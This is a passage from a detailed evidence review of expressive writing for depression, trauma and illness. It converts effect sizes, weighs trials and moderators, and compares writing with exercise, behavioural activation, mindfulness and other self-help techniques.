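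If Frattaroli's 146 studies included all 13 of Smyth's, with the same results, and each study counted equally, a rough calculation gives the other 133 an average effect size of about 0.11.

Later evidence casts doubt on another possible explanation for the lower average, that Smyth's participants were all healthy while some of Frattaroli's were not. Reinhold and colleagues looked again at physically healthy adults, most of them students, and found less benefit than Frattaroli had. Frisina and colleagues and Frattaroli also thought that people with physical illnesses gained more than people with psychological problems, so adding patients shouldn't have lowered the average so much.

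The choice of outcomes matters more. Smyth's figure includes immune measures and doctor visits, for which the early results were good, while Reinhold and colleagues counted only depression questionnaires. This difference can help explain the drop from 0.47 to 0.03, but not the drop to Frattaroli's 0.15, because Frattaroli also averaged over many outcomes. The most likely explanation for the drop to 0.15 is that the early literature was small and was missing disappointing trials, though nobody has separated this effect from that of changes in how researchers ran the later trials.

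### The same results, counted in people

Frattaroli's average can be turned into people with the formulas for converting effect sizes. The first step is from r to d:

d = 2 × 0.075 / √(1 − 0.075²) = 0.150

The chance that a randomly chosen writer is doing better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group is then

Φ(0.150 / √2) = Φ(0.106) = 0.54

For the number needed to treat, suppose that 20% of people would respond without the exercise. On the normal curve, a share of 20% corresponds to a position of −0.842. Adding the effect moves this to −0.692, and the share of the curve below that point is 24.5%. The exercise therefore adds 4.5 responders per 100 people, and

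1 / 0.045 ≈ 22

So 22 people would have to do the exercise for one more of them to respond. The same steps give the other rows.

| Estimate | d | Chance that a writer is doing better | Extra responders per 100 | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth, all outcomes | 0.47 | 63% | 15.5 | 6 |
| Frattaroli, all outcomes | 0.15 | 54% | 4.5 | 22 |
| Guo, depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 | 53% | 3.5 | 28 |
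| Reinhold and colleagues, depressive symptoms | 0.03 | 51% | 0.9 | 118 |

The figures in the last column are less precise than they look. Guo's interval, from 0.04 to 0.21, corresponds to a range from 88 people to 16. The interval from Reinhold and colleagues includes zero, and with an effect of zero, no number of people would be enough. In the two rows that mix outcomes, "responding" is an abstraction, since nobody responds in immune function, grades and mood all at once.

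Smyth used a different conversion, which makes the same effect look bigger, and presented d = 0.47 as a fall in illness from 61% of the comparison group to 38% of the writers. This conversion assumes that about half of all participants fall ill, and it treats the correlation, 0.23, as the difference between the groups' illness rates. It gives a number needed to treat of about 4 instead of 6, and would give 13 instead of 22 for Frattaroli's result. The arithmetic is correct, but a chatbot that quotes "61% to 38%" to someone with low mood is giving them illness rates that no trial observed.

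A small benefit can be worth having if it takes little time. In the trials that Reinhold and colleagues collected, people wrote for an average of 3.8 sessions of 17.5 minutes each, a little over an hour in total. By Frattaroli's estimate, 22 people would have to write for a combined 24 hours or so to produce one extra responder. That is not much time, provided that nobody puts off something more effective because they are writing. By the estimate for depressive symptoms, the combined time is about 130 hours, and there may be no benefit.

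### Why the trauma trials show a larger effect

Gerger and colleagues studied a different population, adults who had been through a trauma and had at least some symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They combined 44 randomised trials with 7,724 participants in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect as well as direct comparisons. For example, if some trials compare expressive writing with neutral writing, and others compare neutral writing with a waiting list, the analysis can estimate the effect of expressive writing against a waiting list even if no trial compared the two directly.

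The main outcome was the severity of PTSD symptoms at each trial's last follow-up, typically at six weeks. Gerger and colleagues report benefits as negative numbers, so the effect of expressive writing appears in their paper as −0.43.

| Treatment | What people did | Benefit over a waiting list (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced writing | Wrote about the trauma with therapist contact or more detailed instructions for each session | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.02) |
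| Psychotherapy | Had an established or experimental therapy for PTSD | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.10) |
| Expressive writing | Wrote about the trauma without a therapist | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.65) |
| Neutral writing | Wrote about something else, such as daily tasks | 0.37 (0.14 to 0.61) |

At first sight, 0.43 contradicts Frattaroli's 0.15. The bottom row of the table resolves most of the conflict. People who wrote about their daily tasks also did better than people on a waiting list, by 0.37. The difference between the two kinds of writing is therefore

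0.43 − 0.37 = 0.06

Frattaroli's 0.15 comes mostly from trials in which the comparison group wrote about neutral subjects, so it should be compared with the 0.06, and it looks high next to that figure. The 0.43 instead compares people who write about a trauma with people who are waiting for treatment. Patients who wrote about neutral subjects did nearly as well as those who wrote about the trauma.

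Part of the 0.37 may come from people on waiting lists putting off helping themselves. But neutral writing may also do some good. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, a systematic review from February 2026, raises the possibility that it is not a true placebo. That would be an odd reason to recommend expressive writing, though, because a person could get most of the gain by describing their day, without the distress of writing about a trauma.

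The advantage over a waiting list also took time to appear. Gerger and colleagues found no significant differences between expressive writing, neutral writing and waiting at the end of treatment. They had low confidence in the comparison between the two kinds of writing, and they rated the risk of bias as high in 30 of the 44 trials and moderate in the rest. Most of the writing trials enrolled people who had some symptoms but would not have qualified for even a partial diagnosis of PTSD.

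There is more reason to doubt the estimate in the top row of the table than its narrow interval suggests. Nine of the 15 trials of enhanced writing compared it only with a waiting list, and in all nine the researchers had helped develop the treatment they were testing. People in the enhanced writing groups also started with slightly milder symptoms than people on the waiting lists. When Gerger and colleagues left those nine trials out, enhanced writing was no longer significantly better than ordinary expressive writing. Enhanced writing and psychotherapy also took more sessions, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from the extra time rather than the treatment itself.

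Van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis (2013), in *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress*, called writing therapy "an evidence-based treatment" for post-traumatic stress. Across five comparisons with waiting lists, they found that it substantially reduced both trauma symptoms and depression in the short term. As Reinhold and colleagues point out, trained therapists conducted the treatment in these trials. A chatbot that cited the meta-analysis to support writing alone with a timer would be citing evidence for a different treatment.

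*Effectiveness of Trauma-Focused Psychological Therapies for Treating Post-traumatic Stress Disorder Symptoms* (2018), a review of trauma after childbirth, gives the most striking estimate in this literature, a benefit of 1.87 for expressive writing three to six months after the birth. The interval runs from 1.13 to 2.60. Taken at face value, the estimate would make writing more than twice as effective as psychotherapy in the table above. It comes from two trials with 174 women in total, one of mothers of very premature babies and the other of mothers of healthy babies after uncomplicated births. The reviewers rated the certainty as low, and the result is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

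### People with cancer and other illnesses

Many later trials took place in hospitals, and cancer patients are the group with the most evidence. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of expressive writing disclosure*, by Abu-Odah, Su and colleagues, covers 34 studies with 4,316 participants in cancer and palliative care, found in searches up to October 2023. They found no benefit for anxiety or depression. They caution that the writing exercises varied a good deal and that many of the studies had weak methods, so some particular version may still help.

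An earlier review of breast cancer trials, *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2015), reached much the same result. It found no difference in psychological health at any follow-up. Patients who did the writing had better physical health, but not in the trials that followed them for more than three months.

Britain's health research programme commissioned a broader assessment, *Does therapeutic writing help people with long-term conditions?* (Nyssen, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), which looked at unguided emotional writing across many chronic illnesses. For depression, the short-term benefit was 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) among 1,563 people, and the long-term benefit was 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.18) among 778. It found no evidence of an effect on anxiety or physiological measures either. The exception was inflammatory joint disease,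 where four studies with 191 patients found disease severity to be lower by 0.61 (0.26 to 0.96) in the short term. Because the assessment covered so many illnesses and outcomes, one good result from a few small studies could easily be due to chance.

The long-term effect on depression in these patients, 0.04, is almost identical to the 0.03 that Reinhold and colleagues found in physically healthy adults. Because the two reviews covered different kinds of participants, this agreement makes both results somewhat more credible.

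Guo's appears to be the most recent general meta-analysis, and the 2026 reviews are narrower. The review of chronic pain found no consistent long-term psychological benefit. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, from April 2026, is more favourable and describes depressive and post-traumatic symptoms as the area with the most consistent gains, but it doesn't pool the results of individual studies. In one study, the average depression score fell from 3.93 to 3.03 (d = 0.29), while anxiety hardly changed. The 0.29 measures change from before to after, so it isn't directly comparable with Guo's 0.12.

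### What a fair adviser could say

Reviewers who use GRADE often signal certainty with a single word: "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. For depressive symptoms, the number of participants and the agreement between trials would support high certainty. Two things count against it. Participants rated their own symptoms and knew what they had been writing about, and Guo's result for a wider set of symptoms points to a slight benefit. Guo's own figure merits only low certainty as a guide to any one symptom, because it combines three. The evidence on physical health is older and the reviews disagree. Put together, the evidence supports a statement like this:

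Expressive writing probably makes little or no lasting difference to depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults without PTSD (moderate certainty). It may slightly reduce depression, anxiety and stress taken together, with about 3 or 4 more people in every 100 improving noticeably (low certainty). In trauma survivors, it may reduce PTSD symptoms more than waiting for treatment does, but hardly more than writing about neutral things (low certainty). Therapist-guided versions may have a larger effect, although most of the supporting trials came from the people who developed those versions (low certainty). In people with cancer, expressive writing may make no difference to anxiety or depression (low certainty). It may slightly and briefly improve physical health (low certainty). Writing about something painful usually makes people feel worse straight afterwards (high certainty).

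## Who benefits from expressive writing and who may feel worse

When an average effect is close to zero, some people may still gain a good deal and others may get worse. Researchers look for such differences by testing moderators, which are features of the people, the procedure or the setting that change the size of an effect. If writing helped people under 30 by 0.3 and had no effect on older people, age would be a moderator.

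### Why moderators are harder to establish than averages

Researchers randomly assign people within a trial to expressive writing or a control group, but they choose how many sessions the trial has. If trials with five sessions show larger effects than trials with two, the extra sessions may be the reason, or the researchers who ran the longer trials may have recruited more distressed people.

To test a moderator by comparing two equal subgroups, a trial also needs four times as many people as it would to detect an average effect of the same size. Splitting the trial doubles the variance of the effect in each subgroup, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles it again. Detecting an average effect of 0.15 takes about 700 people per group, so detecting a difference of 0.15 between subgroups would take about 2,800. Guo pooled dozens of trials, as did Reinhold and colleagues, but each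 had only about 2,000 people per group. If reviewers test 20 moderators that make no difference, on average one will look significant by chance.

The reviews sometimes contradict each other, as one would expect with so little data. According to Rude and colleagues, trials with more women showed larger benefits in Reinhold and colleagues' review, smaller benefits in Smyth's, and no difference in Frattaroli's. College students benefited slightly less than other people in Frattaroli's review but more in Smyth's.

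### Sessions, spacing and topic

Features of the procedure matter more to an adviser, who can change them.

| Feature | Frattaroli | Reinhold and colleagues | Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sessions | Larger benefit | Larger benefit | No difference |
| Longer gaps between sessions | No difference | Larger benefit | Smaller benefit |
| More specific topic | No difference | Larger benefit | No difference by focus of writing |

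The number of sessions has the best support, from two of the three reviews. Frattaroli found better results with at least three sessions of at least 15 minutes each, which most trials used. The three reviews each reached a different conclusion about spacing. In Guo's review, effects were 0.18 larger in trials with gaps of one to three days than in trials with longer gaps, and Simply Psychology's advice describes these shorter gaps as optimal on that basis. But the result for depressive symptoms was the opposite, so an adviser has no good reason to insist on any particular gap.

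Two other sources support giving writers more direction. *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?*, a meta-analysis, found larger effects when researchers set the topic and format of each session than when people wrote freely. *Expressive writing intervention and self-reported physical health outcomes* reports a trial with breast cancer patients, in which only the women who wrote about their own cancer cut their visits to the doctor by more than the neutral writers did. But the researchers grouped these women by the topic they had chosen, and those who chose cancer may have differed in other ways.

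Vukčević Marković and colleagues asked people to write about the COVID-19 pandemic partly because earlier research favoured a specific topic, and the writers ended up more stressed than the comparison group. Other features of the trial may have caused this result, but a specific topic was not enough to prevent it.

### Engagement and acceptance

Rude and colleagues tested whether writing helps only people who put real effort into it. In their study, 833 students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote online for 15 minutes on each of three days. The students were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group received the standard instructions for expressive writing. Another received the same instructions after reading a passage about how common and temporary painful emotions are. The passage encouraged them to be curious about their feelings and as kind to themselves as to a close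 friend. The third group described how they spent their time.

Two weeks after the last session, average depression scores were highest with the standard instructions (21.4), compared with 20.8 with neutral writing and 20.7 with the acceptance passage. These differences were not significant (p = 0.21), and the largest was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The researchers used essay length as a rough measure of engagement. Among the 29% of students who wrote the most, more than about 1,720 words in total, those who had read the acceptance passage were less depressed than both other groups. The standard instructions did no better than neutral writing at any length.

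This result is weaker than it looks, because students chose how much to write after they received their task. The neutral group wrote about 1,230 words on average and the acceptance group about 1,580. If lengths followed a normal curve, about 39% of the acceptance group wrote more than 1,720 words, but only about 14% of the neutral group did. The analysis therefore compares a large share of the acceptance group with a few unusually diligent neutral writers. The comparison between the two kinds of expressive writing is fairer, since those groups wrote similar amounts. But the acceptance instructions were twice as long, and long essays may just come from fluent writers.

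Baum and Rude (2013) had already found that similar acceptance instructions reduced depressive symptoms compared with neutral writing, while standard instructions did not, but the difference between the two kinds of expressive writing was not significant. The acceptance finding has therefore held up in part, though in work from one research group. Because it takes little effort, an adviser can reasonably add a sentence or two about accepting painful feelings without promising that it will help.

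### Teenagers, health workers, new mothers and people in therapy

A meta-analysis of 21 studies of people aged 10 to 18 found an average benefit of 0.13, close to the figure for adults. The benefits ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 for emotional distress, problem behaviour, social adjustment and school participation. Teenagers who started with serious emotional problems gained more in school performance, but few of the other moderators tested made any difference.

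The evidence on health workers is weaker than it first appears. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* found seven studies, five of them Italian, and classed only one as a randomised trial. In one American study, stress among intensive care staff was 0.88 standard deviations lower after a five-session online course than before it. But only 31 of the 58 people who started the course finished it, and the 0.88 includes any improvement that would have happened without the course. A larger study of the same kind of course enrolled 1,103 nurses, of whom 154 completed all five sessions, and found no significant fall in stress. Results for burnout were mixed.

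*Benefits of Expressive Writing on Healthcare Workers' Psychological Adjustment* reports a trial of 55 Italian health workers during the pandemic. They were randomly assigned to write about their deepest feelings or, in the control group, to describe an event objectively, for 20 minutes on three days. A week later, post-traumatic and depressive symptoms had improved more among the expressive writers. The trial was small, and its follow-up was too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

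New mothers may benefit more from expressive writing if they are already distressed. *Evaluation of expressive writing for postpartum health* found no difference in quality of life between expressive writing, neutral writing and usual care after one or six months. But a meta-analysis of five trials with 483 mothers who were already distressed found that writing reduced depression by 0.65 (interval 0.22 to 1.08). This fits the idea that people need some distress to gain from writing. However, the Korean meta-analysis cites studies in which writing did not help people with severe PTSD or eating disorders. People with moderate distress might benefit most, but no trial described here was designed to compare mild, moderate and severe distress.

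People already in therapy may also benefit. Penn State's *Impact of Expressive Writing in a Therapeutic Context* describes a trial by Graf, Gaudiano and Geller (2008) with students in treatment for depression and anxiety. Once a week for two weeks, they wrote for 20 minutes about either their most upsetting experiences or their plans for the day. Depression, anxiety and stress fell more among the expressive writers, whose average stress score went from just over 20 to under 15. Their therapists, who did not know which task each client had, reported that these clients showed more insight and discussed the writing more in sessions. The writing may therefore have worked by giving client and therapist something to talk about, which a person writing alone would not have.

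### People who ruminate

Rumination means going over a problem again and again without getting anywhere, as when someone can't stop thinking about a breakup. Two trials, both described in *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* (Yang and Li, 2020), suggest that expressive writing can help people who do this. In a 2006 trial by Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker, three days of writing reduced depression six months later, apparently by reducing brooding. In a 2008 trial by Sloan and colleagues, depression was also lower at two, four and six months, and the people who brooded most benefited most.

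In Yang and Li's own trial, 19 students either waited or completed five weekly sessions of writing with a counsellor's feedback and daily homework. The students who wrote improved a great deal. But they were asked to look for the good that had come of bad events, so the trial provides little evidence about standard expressive writing.

David Sbarra and colleagues found the opposite in a trial of 90 adults who had separated from their spouses about three months earlier, described in *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation*. One group wrote about their deepest feelings, a second wrote about their feelings as a story of the marriage with a beginning, middle and end, and a third kept a plain record of daily activities. Everyone wrote for 20 minutes on three consecutive days.

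About eight months later, people who had been searching for meaning in the separation were significantly worse off emotionally if they had done either kind of expressive writing. Searchers who had instead recorded their daily activities reported the least distress of anyone. People who weren't brooding did about equally well with all three tasks. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Sbarra's explanation that expressive writing makes brooders repeat the same thoughts, while recording daily activities turns their attention to organising their lives.

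The trial had no group that wrote nothing, so we can't tell whether expressive writing harmed the brooders or a plain diary helped them. The finding is also a moderator effect in a sample of 90, a kind of result that often fails to replicate. Two later papers analysed the same project, with 109 participants, so neither is a replication.

*Tell me a story* (Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues, 2017) found that people who formed a more coherent account of their marital separation were less distressed seven and a half months later. *Impact of Narrative Expressive Writing on Heart Rate, Heart Rate Variability* (Bourassa, Allen and colleagues, 2017) found that writing the story of the marriage lowered heart rate (d = 0.61), while standard expressive writing did not. Some of the people who felt worse may therefore have been physically calmer.

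The conflict between the two earlier trials and the divorce trial remains unresolved. The results may differ because people were brooding about different things. A recent separation keeps bringing new arguments and legal letters, so someone going through one may not yet have a finished story to write. Until someone repeats the divorce trial, advisers should be cautious about suggesting expressive writing to people who are brooding heavily after a breakup.

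Expressive writing needs to be studied separately in bereaved people. *Expressive Writing for Grief* (2025), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, examines the effects of structure, number of sessions, duration and feedback from a therapist. A widow who writes alone gets no such feedback, so she could not judge what to expect from trials that include it.

### Feeling worse after writing

The best-replicated adverse effect is a drop in mood right after a session. It appeared in the 1986 experiment, in the early trials that Smyth pooled, and in the Texas trial after both kinds of expressive writing. For most people the drop passes, and it does not necessarily make the exercise unpleasant overall. New mothers in *Feasibility and acceptability of expressive writing with postpartum women* rated expressive writing as both more positive and more negative than neutral writing.

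The Serbian trial during the pandemic is more worrying, because Vukčević Marković and colleagues measured stress a day after the last of five sessions. The average score had risen from 10.2 to 11.6 among the writers and fallen from 8.3 to 7.2 in the comparison group, a gap between the changes of a little under half a standard deviation. In the published analysis, which adjusts for starting scores, group membership accounted for 14% of the remaining variation in stress and 5% of that in overall distress. The difference was gone a month later, but that finding is based on only 74 of the original 120 people.

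Men and participants over 30 fared worst. The people who wrote were also more distressed when the trial began, with an average total score of 22 against 16 for those who didn't, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference. Vukčević Marković and colleagues suspect that writing during a crisis keeps people's attention on a threat that is still present. However, the Italian health workers who wrote during the same pandemic improved, so writing during an ongoing crisis is not always harmful.

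Two-thirds of the Serbian writers said at the follow-up that the exercise had benefited them, but their symptoms had improved no more than those of people who didn't write. Writing can feel meaningful without relieving symptoms, which may explain why expressive writing has so many sincere admirers, and which makes testimonials poor evidence that it works.

### Written exposure therapy

Written exposure therapy also asks people to write about painful events, but it is a treatment for diagnosed PTSD. *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2022) describes five weekly sessions. The first lasts about an hour and begins with a therapist explaining what PTSD is and why facing the memory should help. The therapist then gives specific instructions, and the patient writes about the trauma for 30 minutes. Afterwards, the therapist checks whether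 the patient had trouble with the writing. The other four sessions take about 45 minutes each and follow the same writing procedure. Patients have no written homework.

In a slightly different version with six sessions, patients write about the details, thoughts and feelings of their worst traumatic event. The therapist ends each session by telling the patient to let memories and feelings about the trauma come during the week (I.M. Matters, *Drugs, writing therapy compared for PTSD in primary care*, 2025). People with PTSD usually push such memories away, and the instruction is meant to break that habit.

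Three trials compared the treatment with longer therapies. In cognitive processing therapy, patients spend 12 sessions learning to recognise and question unhelpful beliefs about the trauma. In prolonged exposure, they repeatedly describe the memory aloud and approach situations they avoid.

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Dropout, written exposure | Dropout, longer therapy | Largest difference in symptom score |
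|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 126 veterans and civilians | Cognitive processing therapy | 6% | 40% | 4.3 points worse |
| 2022 | 169 service members | Cognitive processing therapy | 24% | 45% | 4.0 points worse |
| 2023 | 178 veterans | Prolonged exposure | 13% | 36% | 2.4 points better |

The first row comes from *A Brief Exposure-Based Treatment vs Cognitive Processing Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2018). VA Boston Healthcare System's *Written exposure therapy effective for treating PTSD* (2023) describes the design of the 2023 trial, and HMP Global Learning Network gives the results.

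All three were noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Written exposure therapy met this standard in all three. The first two trials used a generous margin of 10 points on a clinician-rated symptom scale from 0 to 80. The service members who received written exposure therapy improved by only 8.9 points over 30 weeks, which is less than the margin. In the 2018 trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the largest difference between treatments was 9.99 points, just below the margin.

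The two treatments' results were closer than the trial's noninferiority margin required. By week 30, the service members in cognitive processing therapy had improved by 9.3 points, almost the same as the written exposure group. The trial's one-sided 95% confidence limit put written exposure therapy at most 4.6 points behind, or about half of the longer therapy's gain. Written exposure therapy's lower dropout rate seems to come from its shorter length, since Sloan and colleagues found that 24% of participants left each treatment over the first five sessions.

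Sloan, who helped develop the treatment, led all three trials. A larger trial of 700 patients in ordinary primary care had more mixed results. According to I.M. Matters, patients who started with written exposure therapy improved by 12.1 points on a PTSD questionnaire, while those who started with a common type of antidepressant improved by 14.0, a difference that was not significant. But only 31.5% of the therapy group completed every session. Among patients whom the first drug had not helped, those who switched to another drug improved by 9.2 points, more than the 2.3 points for those who added written exposure therapy.

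### Why these trials don't support writing alone

These trials tested five sessions of writing about a trauma as a treatment for PTSD. Every patient had a therapist, so the results do not show what the writing would achieve for someone doing it alone at home.

The researchers also screened people before they started. The 2018 trial excluded anyone with psychosis, unstable bipolar disorder or a high risk of suicide. The 2022 trial excluded people in a suicidal crisis and people with moderate or severe brain injuries. Even after this screening, patients in written exposure therapy had more adverse events linked to the study, most often anxiety, than patients in cognitive processing therapy. These patients had a clinician there to notice and respond, which a person writing at home would not have.

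Trials of unguided writing provide more direct evidence, and their results are much less encouraging. Gerger and colleagues found that expressive writing helped trauma survivors hardly more than neutral writing did. Someone with PTSD who tries it alone and feels no better may conclude that facing the memory doesn't work, and put off a treatment that could help. An adviser can mention that there is a short therapy based on writing and suggest asking a clinician about it.

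### Conditions for a careful recommendation

Some of these conditions rest on a single trial, so they should guide the advice without becoming strict rules.

1. Ask first about flashbacks, nightmares and thoughts of suicide. The trials of written exposure therapy screened their patients and gave them a therapist, so a person with these symptoms needs a professional assessment before writing about a trauma.
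2. Ask whether the person keeps going over the event in search of a reason. If so, suggest planning the coming week or keeping a plain record of the day, because brooders did best with that task in the divorce trial.
3. Be cautious while the crisis is still going on. Writing about the pandemic raised stress in the Serbian trial, though the Italian health workers did better.
4. Suggest at least three sessions of 15 minutes or more, and let the person choose the gaps. Two of the three large reviews favour more sessions, while the findings on spacing conflict.
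5. Encourage the person to accept whatever feelings come up. The Texas trial gives this modest support, mainly among people who wrote a lot.
6. Warn that mood often drops straight after writing. This is the most consistent finding of all.
7. Offer writing as an addition to therapy for someone who already has a therapist. The 2008 trial tested it that way.
8. Agree on a date, perhaps a month ahead, to check sleep, mood and daily life, and suggest other help if they haven't improved. Most of the Serbian writers felt that writing had helped them when their symptoms had improved no more than anyone else's.

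## How other self-help techniques compare, and how much evidence is enough

Whether a chatbot should recommend a technique with a small effect depends on the alternatives. The person who has felt low since a breakup could spend the same evenings running, listing things to be grateful for or working through an online course. If those help much more than expressive writing, a list that puts writing first is out of proportion to the evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

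### The evidence side by side

Self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to recognise and replace unhelpful thoughts and habits, often through a website or an app. In *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) pooled 168 trials of digital programmes in adults with a diagnosed disorder. The programmes were based on this and other therapies, and 49 of the trials were about depression. Guided programmes include support or feedback from a trained person, while users of unguided ones work alone, perhaps with automatic reminders.

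Behavioural activation has fewer parts. People track what they do and schedule more activities they value, on the theory that depression comes from doing little and getting little reward. *Internet-Based Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Alber, Krämer and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 trials of online versions. The main source on exercise is *Exercise for depression* (Clegg, Hill and colleagues, 2026), a Cochrane review of 73 trials.

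*The efficacy of mindfulness apps on symptoms of depression and anxiety* (2023) covers 45 trials of apps that teach people to attend to the present moment without judging it. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) covers 145 papers with 24,804 participants. *Effect of breathwork on stress and mental health* (Fincham, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) includes 12 trials that measured stress after breathing exercises. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviews writing about positive subjects, such as "best possible self" writing, in which people describe a future where everything has gone as well as it could.

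In the table, positive numbers always favour the technique.

| Technique | Outcome | Compared with | Benefit (95% interval) | Certainty, or quality of the trials | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided digital programme | Depression | Usual care | 0.37 (0.08 to 0.66) | Very low certainty | Harrer and colleagues |
| Unguided digital programme | Depression | Usual care | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.63) | Very low certainty | Harrer and colleagues |
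| Online behavioural activation | Depressive symptoms | Waiting list or usual care | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.63) | Some concern about bias in every trial | Alber and colleagues |
| Exercise | Depressive symptoms | No treatment or an inactive control | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) | Low certainty | Clegg and colleagues |
| Mindfulness apps | Depressive symptoms | Control groups | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.31) | Similar result in trials with less risk of bias | *The efficacy of mindfulness apps* |
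| Gratitude exercises | Well-being | Control groups | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.22) | Little sign of publication bias | Choi and colleagues |
| "Best possible self" writing | Mood, optimism and well-being | Mostly neutral writing | No pooled figure | Every study poor or fair | Hoult and colleagues |
| Breathing exercises | Stress | Activities without breathing exercises, or none | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55) | Moderate risk of bias in most trials | Fincham and colleagues |
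| Expressive writing | Depressive symptoms | Mostly neutral writing | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) | Moderate certainty | Reinhold and colleagues |

### Where the comparisons are unfair

Exercise has the largest figure and expressive writing the smallest. That order is probably right for someone with depression, but researchers tested the techniques under such different conditions that the sizes of the gaps between the figures mean little.

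Trials mostly compared expressive writing with neutral writing, a harder test than most of the other techniques faced. An easier test can make the measured effect much larger. In Harrer and colleagues' analysis, unguided programmes for depression had an effect of 0.72 across all comparison groups but only 0.38 against usual care. *The impact of mindfulness apps on psychological processes of change*, a review of outcomes such as awareness, shows the same pattern. The app did better in 65% of comparisons with a passive control group, but in only 30% of those where the control group also had an activity, such as using a different app.

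Slow breathing failed a test as strict as the one for writing. Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023), in *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, randomly assigned 400 people to breathe at about 5.5 breaths a minute, the supposedly calming pace, or at 12. Both groups practised for about ten minutes a day over four weeks, without knowing which pace was the real treatment. Afterwards their stress levels did not differ, so the slow pace apparently added no benefit. Sitting down to breathe regularly might still help, since both groups did that. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health* also raises the possibility that something other than the breathing produced the benefits in earlier trials.

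Exercise has done better in comparisons with strong alternatives. In ten trials that compared it with psychological therapy, the difference in depressive symptoms was only 0.03, a result in which Clegg and colleagues have moderate certainty. Their main figure is less reliable, falling from 0.67 to 0.46 in the seven trials with the soundest methods, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.88. The equivalent figure in the 2013 version of the review, which still appears on the page for Cochrane's *Is exercise effective for treating depression?*, was 0.18 and not significant. Without the weaker trials, the evidence for even the best-supported technique in the table comes from a few hundred people.

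The participants differed too. The trials of exercise, behavioural activation and digital programmes enrolled people with depression, who could improve more than the mostly healthy adults in the writing trials because they started with more symptoms. The gratitude figure measures satisfaction with life, which can rise without depression falling, so the 0.19 for gratitude can't be compared directly with the 0.24 for mindfulness apps.

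Timing may matter most, because the figures for exercise and behavioural activation come from the end of the course, while the one for expressive writing comes from about six months later. Alber and colleagues found that the benefit of behavioural activation had shrunk to 0.12 after six months, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.27, although only two studies had followed people for that long. *Effectiveness of Digital Behavioral Activation Interventions for Depression and Anxiety* (Jia, Macon and colleagues, 2025) included more trials and did find lower depression at six months, but not at twelve. Straight after the last session, expressive writing's benefit was 0.09, compared with 0.49 for behavioural activation, but the two might be close six months later.

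### A tip is not a course

Across all comparison groups, unguided programmes for depression did slightly better than guided ones, at 0.72 against 0.62, but these figures come from different trials with different patients, so they don't show whether human support helps. Two of the trials that Harrer and colleagues describe tested both versions of the same programme, and the guided version did better by 0.27 in one and 0.48 in the other. *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression* reports a smaller advantage of 0.15 from another direct comparison. Programmes that gave no encouragement, not even an automatic reminder, had an effect of 0.47.

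All of these are structured programmes, which offer much more than a line in a chatbot's list of suggestions. *Brief Web-Based Intervention for Depression* (Jelinek and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing such a tip. In this trial of a single automated module on behavioural activation, with 104 German adults, symptoms fell by 17% with the module and 16% with usual care. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* pooled six trials of delivery by people without professional training and found an intermediate benefit of 0.28, on low-quality evidence. The 0.49 came from people who did several weeks of exercises, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's suggestion to "plan something enjoyable this week" would help as much.

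The ranking can change if a chatbot asks about other problems. For insomnia, unguided digital programmes had an effect of 0.90 against usual care, which means about one extra person responded for every three who used them. Harrer and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, one level above their rating for depression. If the person with the breakup has also had insomnia for months, one of these programmes may be the most useful thing a chatbot could suggest, at least for sleep.

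### Writing about good things

Positive writing seems to avoid the drop in mood that follows writing about a trauma. Hoult and colleagues see it as safer for people without support, and note that other researchers have cautioned against doing trauma writing alone at home because of that drop. They found 51 studies of people without a clinical condition, more than half of them university students. Benefits were most consistent for happiness, optimism and positive mood, and less consistent for stress, anxiety and depression.

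The evidence for recommending "best possible self" writing or gratitude letters to someone with low mood is weak. Depression fell in two studies of "best possible self" writing and did not change in two others. It fell in two of three studies of gratitude letters. Positive mood rose in eight studies of "best possible self" writing but not in three others. These counts don't show how large the benefits were.

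The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. Hoult and colleagues rated 32 of them poor, 19 fair and none good. The most common serious flaw, in 24 studies, was that the researchers analysed only the people who finished. If people who don't benefit from an exercise tend to drop out, analysing only those who remain will make it look more effective than it is.

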